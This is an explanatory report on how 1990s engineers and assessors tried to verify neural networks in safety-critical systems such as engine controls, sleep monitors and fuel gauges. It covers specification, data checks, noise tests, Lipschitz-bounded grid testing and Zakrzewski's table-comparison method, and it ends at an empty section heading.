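# Verifying neural networks in safety-critical systems: the methods of the 1990s and their limits

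## Neural networks in safety-critical systems of the 1990s

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function whose constants come from examples instead of from a designer's equations. A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or do serious damage. In the 1990s engineers began to use neural networks in safety-critical medical instruments, industrial plant and engine controls, and assessors had to judge whether the resulting systems were safe to use. In *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (1996), a master's thesis written at Aston University for the certification company Lloyd's Register, Paven found no established method for making that judgement.

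### What a network computes

A neural network can be written as y = f(x; w), where x is the list of inputs (an engine's speed, load and temperature, say), y is the output (the ignition timing), and w is a list of adjustable constants called weights. Once the weights are fixed, the same x always gives the same y. In a feed-forward network, signals run from input to output without loops, so computing y takes a fixed and fairly small number of arithmetic operations.

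Training sets the weights. The developer collects pairs (xₙ, tₙ), where tₙ is the output that the network should have given for input xₙ, and measures the total error, usually as a sum of squares:

E(w) = Σₙ [f(xₙ; w) − tₙ]²

An optimisation program starts from random weights w and repeatedly makes small changes that lower E, until no small change lowers it further. The result may be only a local minimum, with much better weights elsewhere. Most algorithms end up in a minimum close to where they started, so two runs on identical data can produce different networks. In *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, Nabney, Paven and colleagues therefore recommend several runs from different random starts.

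The aim of training is generalisation, meaning good performance on inputs the network was not trained on. A low E does not guarantee this. Measurements contain noise, and a network with enough weights can fit every noisy reading exactly while its output swings wildly between them, a problem called overfitting. Developers estimate generalisation by holding some data back. As training continues, the error on the training data keeps falling, while the error on the held-back data typically falls to a minimum and then starts to rise.

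Two kinds of feed-forward network dominated industrial use. With one hidden layer and one output, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) computes

y = c + Σⱼ vⱼ tanh(bⱼ + Σᵢ wⱼᵢ xᵢ)

Each hidden unit j takes a weighted sum of the inputs and squashes it with tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The output is a weighted sum of the results. A radial basis function (RBF) network has hidden units that respond to distance instead. With the common bell-shaped unit it computes

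y = c + Σⱼ vⱼ exp(−‖x − mⱼ‖² / 2sⱼ²)

where mⱼ is a stored centre and sⱼ a width. The unit's response is 1 at the centre and about 0.01 three widths away.

The difference between tanh and RBF units matters to an assessor. A tanh unit stays close to −1 or 1 over large parts of the input space, so changing one weight can shift the output almost everywhere. MLPs tend to interpolate well between data points, as Paven notes, but their training is slow and may miss the best solution. An RBF unit responds only near its centre, so every unit is close to zero far from the training data, and the surrounding system can use that as a warning. RBF networks also train faster, because a clustering program places the centres and linear algebra then gives the output weights. However, they grow rapidly with the number of inputs. With ten centres along each axis, a network needs 100 units for two inputs and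 a million for six.

With enough hidden units, either kind of network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. Suitable weights therefore exist, but training is not guaranteed to find them from the available data.

### Why industry wanted networks, and where it used them

Nabney and colleagues use a marine engine to explain the appeal of neural networks. The conventional way to model the engine is to work out the physics and program the equations, which in principle can be done without an engine. The alternative is to record how a running engine behaves and fit a network to the data. This is useful when the physics is poorly understood or the equations are impractical to solve.

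Car ignition was a good candidate for a neural network. Engine controllers of the time looked up the ignition timing in tables, typically with each input variable divided into 16 bands. Three inputs give 4,096 cells and four give 65,536, and test engineers could fill only a fraction of them by experiment. The software interpolated linearly between the measured values, which left kinks in the control surface. Aston University and a manufacturer of engine controllers set out to replace this interpolation with a network. When assessors examined their work, the partners had shown only that the approach was feasible on part of the problem.

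Chemical engineers had similar reasons for using neural networks. Himmelblau (2000), in *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Chemical Engineering*, wrote that networks could supply good empirical models of complex nonlinear processes. Kosiński and Kozłowski (1998), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, also cited speed and tolerance of noisy or incomplete inputs. But Lennox and colleagues (2001), in *Industrial application of neural networks*, worked with 24 companies for two years and concluded that many applications did not justify a network.

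For safety, the most useful way to sort the applications is by what stands between a wrong output and harm:

- Advising a person. Questar, an instrument from Oxford University and Oxford Instruments, used RBF networks to score how awake a patient was, second by second, from recordings of brain activity. It analysed a night's sleep in ten seconds, where an expert needed about an hour. Clinicians used it as a diagnostic aid, so a bad score still had to get past a doctor.
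- Monitoring a machine. One application that Lennox and colleagues describe detected faults in a vitrification process, which turns material into glass. A missed fault does harm only when the process has also gone wrong.
- Closing a control loop. Their other application was predictive control of a gasoline engine, in which a controller uses a model to forecast how the engine will respond to possible settings and picks the best. The engine's response then feeds into the next decision, too fast for a person to step in.

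According to Paven, even live control systems of the mid-1990s more often used the network as a model inside a conventional controller than as the controller itself. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, attributed the slow uptake partly to the difficulty of showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. Nearly a decade later, Kurd and Kelly, in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, found that networks in safety-critical work were still typically limited to giving advice, because nobody had produced a convincing safety argument for anything more. Industry has since moved beyond advisory uses. Safety+Health's *British agency report looks at AI in safety and health* describes a survey of about 250 cases of AI in development or use, in which control of vehicles, robots and process plant is one of the four main areas.

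### What the assessor has to show

Verification means showing that a system meets its stated requirements. Validation means showing that the requirements and the system suit the real task, so a network can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose an ignition network must stay within two degrees of the measured timing at 500 listed test points. Checking the network at those points is verification. Asking whether two degrees is tight enough, or whether any of the points represents a cold engine on a steep hill, is validation.

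Writers of the period used "verification" and "validation" loosely. Paven uses "model validation" to mean checking compliance with the specification, which this report calls verification. Kosiński and Kozłowski treat the two as a single stage, in which the developer runs the trained network on separate test data. Neural network developers also call the data they use to choose between candidate networks a "validation set", which has little to do with validation in the safety sense.

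The available verification methods also depend on whether a network is fixed or adaptive. The weights of a fixed network never change after development, so its behaviour is deterministic and an assessor can analyse it before installation. An adaptive network keeps adjusting its weights in use, so verification has to continue while the system runs, as Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*. Some systems, including NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, combined fixed and adaptive networks.

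Engineers had a sound reason to want networks that kept learning after deployment. Engines wear, so a network fitted to a new engine gradually becomes a less accurate model of it. But learning changes the network's weights, and evidence gathered before a change is of little use in assessing the network afterwards. Paven left adaptive networks out of his guidelines because the problem of how to assess them was unsolved. Kurd and Kelly give a ban on learning after deployment as a typical example of sacrificing performance to support a safety argument.

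### How rare a dangerous failure has to be

Outside aviation, the main reference was IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, which was still a draft when Paven used it. It covers functional safety, the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and higher levels require dangerous failures to be rarer. The standard's publisher, IEC (2022), defines integrity to include both random hardware failures, such as a worn relay, and systematic failures, such as software errors. A fixed network's mistakes are systematic, since the same input always produces the same wrong output.

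The unit depends on how often the safety function has to act. Guidance from HSE, Britain's Health and Safety Executive, uses the probability of failure on demand for functions that act once a year or less, and failures per hour for those that act more often or continuously. According to on-demand figures from the manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 0.01 and 0.1, and each further level is ten times stricter, down to between 0.00001 and 0.0001 for SIL 4. A SIL 2 shutdown system that a plant calls on once a year would fail dangerously about once in 100 to 1,000 years. Higher levels also require more work, and Zhang and Li note that the standard's highly recommended techniques for them include formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system meets a formal requirement.

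The target in civil aviation is far stricter. Under *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an advisory circular of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a failure condition that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must be "extremely improbable", which usually means less than one occurrence in 10⁹ flight hours. According to the training company Sassofia (2024), European guidance describes such a condition as one not expected to occur in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. The one-in-10⁹ figure is consistent with this. A thousand aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years log 90 million hours, and at the target rate the expected number of such failures is 0.09. The FAA replaced the circular in 2024, but the new version, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), still ties the allowed probability of a failure to its severity.

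The target applies to a failure condition of the aeroplane rather than to each component, so less reliable components can meet it by backing each other up. Two channels that fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, will both fail in the same hour about once in 10¹⁰ hours. This calculation would not apply to two copies of one trained network, because an input that makes one fail will also make the other fail. Kosiński and Kozłowski ask for a level similar to 10⁻⁹ per hour from networks in control systems generally. That is stricter than necessary for a network with an independent backup, but about right for one that acts alone.

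### Why assurance based on code did not carry over

The FAA did not apply these probabilities directly to software because, according to its 1988 circular, nobody can assess the number or kind of errors that remain after development and testing. For software, it instead referred to DO-178A, an industry document on how to develop and control airborne code. This type of assurance depends on someone writing down what the program must do, programmers turning that into code, and reviewers and testers tracing each requirement to the lines that implement it.

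With a network, the chain lacks a proper specification to start from. Developers use networks largely because they cannot write the rule down. In Questar's case, no one had an exact formula for wakefulness, so recordings had to stand in for it. Nabney and colleagues accept that a precise functional specification is impossible at the start of such a project. Morgan and Austin (1995), in *Safety critical neural networks*, found no "rigid" way to specify a network, meaning one "not open to misinterpretation". They doubted that the simplicity of a network, compared with a large program, would make proof fairly easy once such a specification was available. The problems people give to networks tend to lack solutions that anyone can describe formally, so Morgan and Austin looked to more complete testing instead.

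Nabney and colleagues compare the general software that trains and runs networks to a compiler, training to compilation, and the finished weights to machine code. The general software is small enough that an assessor can certify it fairly easily by ordinary means. But even if it works correctly, the weights may define a dangerous function. Ordinary coverage measures do not help either. In conventional code, different inputs can cause different branches to run, so testers check that their tests have executed every statement. The program that evaluates an MLP does the same multiplications for every input, so a single test executes nearly all of it.

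Engineers can't check a neural network by reading its weights as they would read code, because no particular weight stands for "cold engine" or "low speed". Kurd and Kelly describe the function of a typical network as scattered across all its weights. Morgan and Austin add that engineers normally handle a complex design by splitting it into parts they can check separately, but a network is hard to split into useful parts.

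If a developer replaces the training data, the same code with the same number of units computes a different function. Nabney and colleagues conclude that the data is part of the "program" and needs the same control as other project documents. Developers should also record the random seeds so that someone else can reproduce the network. The training data constrains the function where it is dense, but where it is sparse the function can do almost anything. Unlike a bug in a conventional program, a gap in the training data does not appear anywhere in the code.

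Nabney and colleagues thought formal proof generally impractical, but held that a network built methodically and tested properly could be verified about as effectively as conventional software. They noted that ordinary controllers also rely on models fitted to data and on rules of thumb about safety margins. A statistical method might even be an advantage, since safety arguments usually deal in probabilities of failure. Kurd and Kelly disagreed. They found earlier work too dependent on tests, and for highly critical uses they wanted arguments from analysis as well. Nabney and colleagues based their optimism on two studies, one of a diagnostic aid and one of an early prototype. These studies are decent support for using networks in advisory roles, but very little support for relying on a network alone to keep an aircraft in the air.

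### The example network

A very small network will serve to compare the methods. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = tanh(x₁ + x₂) − tanh(x₁ − x₂)

This is an MLP with two hidden units. The first has input weights 1 and 1 and output weight 1. The second has input weights 1 and −1 and output weight −1. The constants b and c are all zero. The weights were chosen to make hand calculation easy, not learned from training data.

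The safety requirement is that y never falls below −0.1 for any x₁ and x₂ in the permitted range. This is a single inequality over a stated set of inputs, so it is as rigid as Morgan and Austin wanted. It covers only safety, so a network that always output zero would satisfy it but be useless.

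## Specifying the task and checking the data

The example network has a short, exact requirement, that y never falls below −0.1. Developers of real networks rarely gave an assessor anything so exact. They had a general aim, a collection of recordings and a trained network, so the assessor first had to find out what the network was supposed to do and whether the recordings described that task.

Aston University and Lloyd's Register wrote guidelines for this job. Paven did the first year's work, and Fischer (1997) did the second, in another thesis titled *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*. The guidelines, meant for software assessors rather than neural network specialists, were confidential, but Paven published the good-practice rules they were based on. The rules cover MLPs and RBF networks that either sort inputs into classes or predict a number. The team estimated that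 these made up 70–80% of applications in process modelling and control.

### The life cycle step by step

Paven divides a project into seven steps. His rules give the assessor something to look for at each.

| Step | What the developer produces | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Specification | Aims and a measure of success | Numerical targets, a list of unsafe outputs, the cost of each kind of error |
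| 2. Data collection | Samples and expert knowledge | A known origin, conditions that match those of use, examples of every known failure |
| 3. Data analysis | Plots, cleaned data, a choice of inputs | Gaps, faulty readings, missing values, inputs with two valid outputs |
| 4. Model development | Several trained networks | Simple models for comparison, repeated random starts, separate data sets |
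| 5. Model validation | Test results | Targets met on unused data, evidence for each assumption |
| 6. Integration | The network inside its system | Ordinary software tests of the interfaces and of the code around the network |
| 7. Operation and maintenance | Monitoring and retraining | Checks for wear and for changed conditions, new tests after retraining |

Projects rarely follow this list in order. Nobody can predict a network's accuracy before training it, so both teams the assessors visited first made a quick pass through the cycle to see whether the idea worked at all. An assessor therefore has to examine how the team ran the project as well as how the network performed. Nabney and colleagues consider neither kind of evidence sufficient alone.

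To examine the project, an assessor must be able to repeat it. The random seeds fix the starting weights and the data split, but repeating the project also requires the exact data sets, program versions, learning rate and stopping rule. For high integrity levels, Paven adds the machine's numerical precision. With these records, an assessor can retrain the network and check whether it ends up with the same weights.

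### Targets and the cost of errors

A specification can state how large an error is acceptable and where, even though it cannot give the exact function. Paven gives the example of a network whose error must stay within 1% of the predicted value above 100 °C and within 5% elsewhere. He also wanted the specification to include the range of each input, the outputs that could put the equipment into a dangerous state, and any exact property that the network must have. Ranges alone describe the inputs poorly. In an engine, for example, some combinations of speed, load and temperature never occur even though each value is within its range, so the region that matters may be much smaller than the ranges suggest.

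The developer of a network that classifies inputs also has to know how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose a screening network reports a 5% probability of a tumour. If a missed tumour does 100 units of harm and a false alarm does 1, then calling the patient healthy has an expected harm of 0.05 × 100 = 5, and raising the alarm has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. Raising the alarm is therefore the better choice, and it remains so down to a probability of about 1%. If both mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%. A developer who never asks doctors about these harms still sets a threshold, and may set one that gives the wrong decision for every patient whose tumour probability is between 1% and 50%.

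### Data in place of code

Since the training data determines what the network computes, a fault in the data has the same effect as a programming error. Paven expected developers to spend 30–40% of their time on the data. One of his examples is a sensor that returns no reading above a certain value. Deleting the incomplete records removes exactly the high values. Filling each gap with the average of the other readings is worse, because it turns high values into ordinary ones. If the developer fills the gaps in the test data the same way, the test will not show the error.

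A single outlier in the training data can badly distort a network's output, so developers normally remove outliers. But readings from a rare equipment failure also look like outliers, and a network trained without them will not detect that failure later. Only someone who knows the equipment can tell a faulty reading from a real failure.

The developer then splits the data into three sets, for training, choosing between candidate networks, and the final test. No record may appear in two sets, and nobody should use the test set before the end. Measurements taken over time should not be split at random. Two readings one second apart are nearly identical, so if one goes into training and the other into the test, the network can score well by remembering the first. Paven preferred to cut such data into three continuous stretches.

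Developers often train on equal numbers from each class so that the network does not learn to always predict the most common one. They then have to correct its outputs for how common each class is in practice. If half the training patients had tumours but only 1% of patients in practice do, an output of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in the training population. Multiplying by the odds in practice, 1 to 99, gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 4%.

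### Why few tests of representativeness existed

The test set should resemble the data the network will receive in use. Nabney and colleagues admitted that there were "few, if any, useful tests" for shortcomings in this respect. A lack of research only partly explains this.

An assessor checking whether a sample matches the conditions of use needs to know those conditions, but usually knows them only from another sample. If their true distribution were known, correcting for a mismatch would be easy. Suppose 90% of the test points come from a warm engine, with an average error of 1%, and 10% from a cold engine, with an average error of 10%. The overall average error is 1.9%. For a delivery van that spends half its time cold, reweighting the test points gives the right figure, 5.5%. But the assessor doesn't know how much of its time the van will spend cold. Paven concluded that the hard part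 was getting the first representative data set, and that the best anyone could do was probably to improve how it was collected.

"Representative" can also mean either that a data set contains every situation that matters or that it contains situations in their natural proportions, and these two aims conflict. If a fault affects one reading in 100,000, a random sample of 10,000 readings has about a 90% chance of containing no example of it. A developer who wants the fault in the data has to add it, which makes the proportions wrong. Paven suggested deciding what to add by using failure mode analysis, a systematic listing of the ways in which equipment can fail, but noted that it generally cannot guarantee an example of every failure.

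Coverage gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Paven quotes a rule of thumb for two-class problems that the training set needs at least W/ε examples, where W is the number of weights and ε the tolerated error rate. A network with ten inputs, six hidden units and one output has 73 weights, including the constants, so a 1% error rate requires 7,300 examples. This was feasible when training sets usually held fewer than 10,000. But dividing each of the ten inputs into ten bands creates 10¹⁰ cells, and 7,300 examples leave practically all of them empty. The rule may therefore be a fair guide to average accuracy without showing how the network behaves in the empty cells.

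Fischer discussed in more detail how to model the density of the data, meaning how closely the points lie in each region. He favoured a sum of a few bell-shaped functions, which a standard program can fit quickly. Such a model shows where data is sparse, but not whether data should be there. Fischer warned at the outset that developers would not always find clear-cut rules for data quality.

### Checking the assumptions about noise

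Minimising the sum of squared errors is the best way to fit a network if the noise in the targets follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread everywhere. Most developers used this method without asking whether the noise in their data met that condition.

The assumption of constant noise matters most when someone relies on the network's stated margin of error. For example, ignition data might have noise with a standard deviation of 1° at idle and 3° at full load, with equal numbers of readings from each. A developer who assumes constant noise estimates √((1 + 9)/2) ≈ 2.2° and quotes a margin of ±4.5°, expecting it to hold 95% of the time. It holds only 86% of the time at full load but almost always at idle, so the overall rate is 93%, and a check that averages over all the readings would hardly reveal the problem.

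Fischer's practical checks, from his second year, start with the residuals, the differences between the network's outputs and the targets. A histogram of residuals is a weak test. When he trained a network on 100 noisy points from a sine wave, the histogram did not look clearly normal even though the noise was. A normal quantile plot worked better. It plots the sorted residuals against the values expected from a normal distribution, so normal noise gives a straight line. The residuals from his well-trained network formed a straight line. When he trained the network only on inputs between 0.1 and 0.4 and tested it on inputs from 0 to 0.7, the points left the line at the upper end.

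For a numerical verdict he proposed the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which takes the largest gap D between the observed and the expected cumulative distributions. For more than 100 residuals, D should stay below

√(−ln(α/2) / 2n)

where n is the number of residuals and α the accepted chance of a false alarm. With 500 residuals and α = 5%, the limit is about 0.06. A second test checks that the residuals average zero. In an undertrained network they averaged −0.23 with a standard deviation of 0.85, which for 100 points is 2.7 standard errors from zero.

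These checks cannot distinguish bad noise assumptions from a bad network, since both distort the residuals. They also pool the residuals from all inputs, so they can miss noise that varies with the input, as in the ignition example. Paven had hoped for a rule of thumb for the maximum tolerable noise. Fischer found none in the literature and doubted that one could work.

Fischer also dealt with noise in the inputs, which the usual methods ignored. If the noise is small, its effect on the output is roughly the noise multiplied by the slope of the function. In the example network at x₁ = x₂ = 0.5, the slope is −0.58 with respect to x₁ and 1.42 with respect to x₂. Independent sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each input gives the output a standard deviation of 0.01 × √(0.58² + 1.42²) ≈ 0.015. At x₁ = x₂ = 0, the same noise gives a standard deviation of 0.02. Fischer's full formula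 adds a term for uncertainty in the weights. He described the method as very new and said it needed much more research.

### A test for inputs with two valid outputs

Ordinary networks do badly on tasks that have more than one right answer. Fischer illustrates this with a robot arm. The joint angles determine the position of the hand, but the elbow can bend either way to reach the same position.

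For example, suppose the arm has two links of length 1 and the network predicts the elbow angle from the distance between shoulder and hand. At a distance of 1, the angle is either +120° or −120°. A network trained to minimize squared error learns the average of the targets, which is 0° if both angles are equally common. At 0° the arm is straight, which puts the hand at a distance of 2 instead of 1.

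Paven devised a test that needs no trained network. For each record, the test finds the record with the closest input and computes Δ, the difference between the two outputs. If the function is smooth and gives one output for each input, the two outputs differ by little more than the noise.

| Distance | Elbow angle | Nearest other distance | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +120° | 1.01 | 239° |
| 1.01 | −119° | 1.00 | 239° |
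| 1.41 | +90° | 1.42 | 180° |
| 1.42 | −90° | 1.41 | 180° |
| 1.73 | +60° | 1.74 | 119° |
| 1.74 | −59° | 1.73 | 119° |

If the angle sensor is good to 2°, values of Δ above 100° cannot be noise, and the test has found the problem.

This check can easily pass faulty data. Suppose the engineers had recorded the arm with the elbow up near 1.00, down near 1.41 and up again near 1.73. Each record's nearest neighbour would then have the elbow on the same side, every Δ would be about 1°, and the data would pass. Paven assumed that the data set was representative, which an assessor cannot confirm.

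He identified other weaknesses himself. The gap between the two answers may vary. Here it falls from 240° at a distance of 1 to zero when the arm is straight. A histogram of Δ then shows one broad spread instead of two separate peaks, and an assessor who does not know the size of the noise may mistake the whole spread for noise. In other cases, the function may have two values only in a small region. If that region holds 100 of 10,000 records, and half of those have their nearest neighbour on the other branch, only 0.5% of the Δ values are large. The test can also raise false alarms, because a faulty reading or a hole in the data produces a large Δ too.

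Plotting Δ against the input would expose the first two cases. Multiple inputs would have to be combined on one axis, which loses information, and Paven had not tried this. He had run only a few tests, all on small artificial problems. Fischer judged the method not very effective, since plots stop being useful beyond a few variables. He turned to mixture density networks, which predict a distribution of outputs for each input, so that two answers appear as two peaks. These networks are a better tool, but they give the assessor another trained model to check.

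### What the assessors found in two real projects

The first case study was Questar, the sleep monitor. Its developers had tested it thoroughly by the standards of the time. They compared it with hand-made sleep charts on 7,200 test samples and ran diagnostic tests under clinical conditions. It agreed with an expert's analysis as well as a second expert did. But according to Paven, two clinicians who agree 80% of the time are doing very well. A test against such uncertain labels cannot establish a low error rate, however many samples it uses.

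The written specification was less impressive. It existed early on, but the main developer said that the team had not used it much. The developers set the performance targets only at the end, when they already had the results, so they were unlikely to miss them. Nobody had asked clinicians how serious the different kinds of mistake would be. The developers had also trained on equal numbers of examples from each class without correcting the outputs afterwards. They gave the assessors an acceptable reason for this, but had not written it down.

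The data raised more serious doubts. Hospitals used several types of recorder, and nobody had measured how far their readings differed. All the training data came from young, healthy women, on the grounds that age, sex and health do not affect the relevant features of brain activity. This looks like an untested assumption, because the instrument was meant for people with sleep disorders, although Paven considered it a sensible use of expert knowledge. The developers had also built error bars, or margins of error around each output, but these were unreliable on new data. The instrument tended to classify unfamiliar inputs as "awake" and did not flag them as unfamiliar.

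The sources disagree about which type of network Questar used. Nabney and colleagues report that it used RBF networks, but according to Paven's more detailed appendix, the final design had two MLPs and the developers rejected RBF networks as too slow. The appendix is probably more reliable.

Paven thought the developers should have treated Questar as safety-critical, because a patient with an undetected sleep disorder may fall asleep while driving. A doctor's review protects the patient only if the doctor can recognise a bad score.

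In the second case study, the ignition network, the developers wanted good performance, low emissions, fuel economy and pleasant driving, but had not said which mattered most. These aims conflict, and their order of priority determines what error the training should minimise. Without that order, the trade-off depends on whichever error function was chosen. The team had also assumed that the noise was normally distributed with constant variance, without testing this or checking how much the result depended on it. Early findings were scattered through notebooks, and the assessors had trouble tracing features of the design back to requirements.

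Neither team had built its system with assessment in mind, and Aston was a partner in the second project. Applying the guidelines still revealed real faults in work by capable developers. A team could correct most of them by documenting its work earlier, but correcting the problems with the recorders and the unfamiliar inputs required new measurements and new parts of the system.

### Partial requirements

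Nabney and colleagues expected the gaps in specification to shrink as the field matured. They proposed deriving minimum performance from safety arguments at the start and tightening the figures after the feasibility stage. This would have helped Questar but would not have produced a complete specification. Paven's own advice was to program any part of a task that has an efficient conventional solution and leave only the rest to the network, which means the network always gets the part that nobody can specify.

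An exception is a network that serves as a fast approximation to equations that are known but take too long to solve. An assessor can compare the network's output with the slow calculation at any input. Tasks such as scoring sleep have no such reference.

Developers could usually state only partial requirements, such as a limit on the output, a maximum rate of change, or a rule that shifting a letter sideways must not change how the network reads it. For the ignition network, an engineer can say that the timing must never go past the point where it damages the engine, even without knowing the best timing for every condition. Proof methods could check a network only against requirements of this kind. That may be enough for safety when the dangerous outputs are simple to describe. But when the danger is a wrong answer, as in a diagnosis, a proof about output limits does little to establish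 safety, and the argument has to rely on the data.

Developers now specify more of the task in writing. In *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024) expects applicants to define an operational design domain (the conditions in which the network will work) and to show that their data is complete and representative for that domain. In November 2025 the agency proposed formal specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Article 10 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) will require the data sets of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose.

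Once the domain is written down, developers can check part of the data's coverage by counting. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, which is usually too many to cover, but a developer can check that each of the 405 pairs of levels from different conditions occurs somewhere in the data. This check covers only the listed conditions, so Questar's data could have passed if its developers had left the type of recorder off their list.

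## Testing over a continuous input space

Counting combinations works for conditions with a few levels, such as the type of recorder in a hospital. Speed, load and temperature vary continuously, so any list of tests leaves gaps between the tested values. Developers usually tested the network on data resembling its training data. In *Verification and validation of neural networks*, Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) thought this was adequate for most systems but not for safety-critical ones.

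### What a test shows about nearby inputs

Suppose an assessor tests the example network on a grid, with x₁ and x₂ each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. This takes 11 × 11 = 121 tests. The lowest output is 0, which is above the limit of −0.1.

Now suppose the network had a third hidden unit, bell-shaped and centred on (0.55, 0.05), with a width of 0.005 and an output weight of −1. The nearest grid points are 14 widths from the centre, so the unit contributes less than 10⁻⁴³ at any of them. All 121 tests would give the same results as before, but the output at (0.55, 0.05) would be −0.93.

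A finer grid would catch this dip but miss a narrower one. So tests alone, however many, prove nothing about untested inputs. The assessor also needs a limit on how fast the output can change. The tests miss the dip only because it is so steep. On its sides, the output changes by up to 121 per unit of x₁.

A Lipschitz constant is a limit of this kind. Let ‖x − z‖ be the largest difference between x and z in any single input, a measure of distance known as the maximum norm. Then L is a Lipschitz constant of the function f if

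|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L ‖x − z‖

for all permitted x and z. On a grid with spacing h, every point is within h/2 of some test point in each input. Its output therefore differs from the output at that test point by at most Lh/2. If the lowest output in all the tests is m, then the output everywhere is at least

m − Lh/2

For a smooth function, the smallest valid L is the largest value that |∂f/∂x₁| + |∂f/∂x₂| + … reaches anywhere in the permitted range. In the example network, the slopes are s₁ − s₂ with respect to x₁ and s₁ + s₂ with respect to x₂, where

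s₁ = 1 − tanh²(x₁ + x₂) and s₂ = 1 − tanh²(x₁ − x₂)

The absolute values of the two slopes add up to twice the larger of s₁ and s₂. Since both s₁ and s₂ lie between 0 and 1, this sum is at most 2, so L = 2.

With m = 0 and h = 0.1, the output is at least 0 − 2 × 0.1/2 = −0.1 everywhere. The 121 tests therefore prove the requirement, but they leave no margin for rounding errors, so a careful assessor would use a slightly finer grid.

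Placing the test points better reduces the number of tests needed. The lowest outputs lie along the edge x₂ = 0, where a grid that includes the edges has 11 of its test points. If the assessor divides the square into 6 × 6 cells and tests the centre of each, the lowest test output is 0.079 and no point in the square is more than 1/12 from the nearest centre. The output is then at least 0.079 − 2/12 ≈ −0.087, so 36 tests are enough.

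### How the number of tests grows

The number of grid points is the number of points per axis raised to the power of the number of inputs. The table is based on a constant L and a computer that runs 10,000 tests a second.

| Inputs | Tests at h = 0.1 | Time | Tests at h = 0.05 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 121 | 0.01 seconds | 441 | 0.04 seconds |
| 5 | 161,051 | 16 seconds | 4.1 million | 7 minutes |
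| 10 | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ | 30 days | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 53 years |
| 20 | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 2 billion years | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 900 trillion years |

Faster computers help little. At h = 0.1, a machine a million times faster can handle fewer than six additional input variables in the same time. The table also understates the testing required because it holds L fixed. In the maximum norm, L is a sum of slopes, and each additional input variable adds its own.

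An assessor can save tests by using large cells where the output is far from the limit and small ones where it is close. This can help a great deal, but the number of tests still grows exponentially with the number of inputs if the output is close to the limit over much of the input space.

### The cost of overestimating the slope

A line of algebra gives the exact L for the example network, but for a network with dozens of units, an assessor can normally find only an upper bound. The simplest method is to find the largest factor by which each layer can magnify a change in its input, then multiply these factors.

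In the maximum norm, the growth of a layer of weights is the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit. Each hidden unit of the example network has input weights of size 1 and 1, so the first layer can at most double a change. The tanh function has a slope of at most 1, so it does not enlarge the change. The output weights, 1 and −1, can at most double it again. The product is L = 4, twice the true value.

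This bound is valid but too high, because no single change of the inputs achieves the worst case in both layers. The first hidden unit changes most when x₁ and x₂ move in the same direction, while the second changes most when they move in opposite directions.

With L = 4, the assessor has to halve h to get the same guarantee, which increases the grid from 121 tests to 441. For ten inputs, halving h increases the testing time from 30 days to 53 years. Overestimates also multiply from layer to layer. If each of six layers contributes a factor of two, the estimate of L is 64 times too large, and a network with five inputs needs about a billion times as many tests.

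### Networks that replace lookup tables

In the late 1990s Zakrzewski, an engineer working on aircraft fuel systems, turned the grid argument into a practical test procedure. Zakrzewski's patent, *Method of verifying pretrained neural net mapping for use in safety-critical software*, considers a fuel gauge that uses a table to convert the position of the fuel surface, described by three coefficients, into the quantity of fuel in a tank. With 21 values of each coefficient, the table has 9,261 entries, while a network with 20 hidden units needs only 101 weights. The European Patent Office (2003) gives the patent's filing date as December 1999.

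Zakrzewski saw only one difference between a table and a fixed network that mattered for certification. The software reads a table by interpolating between neighbouring entries, so the result never goes outside the range of those entries, and an engineer can find the largest and smallest possible outputs by inspecting the table. Nobody can read the range of a network off its weights in the same way. His procedure supplies the missing bounds:

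1. Fix a lower and an upper limit for each input, and clip anything outside them in the same way for the network and the table.
2. Lay a uniform grid over this region, at least as fine as the grid of the table.
3. Calculate the difference between the network and the table at every grid point.
4. Use the weights and the table entries to limit how fast the two functions can change.
5. Bound the difference inside each cell, and take the worst cell as the result for the whole region.

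If the bounds come out too wide, the assessor refines the grid and repeats the last steps.

The grid argument gives a simple form of the bound. If f is the network and φ the table, the error at any point is at most the error at the nearest test point plus (L_f + L_φ)h/2. Novello (2024) presents this version with the test points at the centres of the cells. The bound is pessimistic because it allows for the network rising as steeply as possible where the table falls as steeply as possible, even though a well-trained network rises where the table rises.

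Zakrzewski therefore also compared the slopes of the two functions at the corners of each cell and bounded how fast those slopes could change. This can greatly reduce the number of tests. For example, if a fuel gauge has inputs and output scaled from 0 to 1, and L is 2 for both functions, the simple bound requires 401³, or about 64 million, tests to keep the uncertainty between test points down to 0.5% of a full tank. If the slopes of the network and the table differ by at most 0.1 at the corners, and the limits on how fast the slopes change add up to 10, his formula gives about the same uncertainty with 51³, or about 133,000, tests.

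Zakrzewski measured distance in a straight line instead of using the maximum norm, and gave several formulas for the growth rate. On the example network, the simplest gives 2.83 and the best gives 2, which is exact for this kind of distance. But the best formula needs a program that calculates eigenvalues, and he acknowledged that certifiers might not accept one. He also suggested calculating separate limits for each cell, since most hidden units in a small cell are far from their steepest point.

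### Why a reference table helped so much

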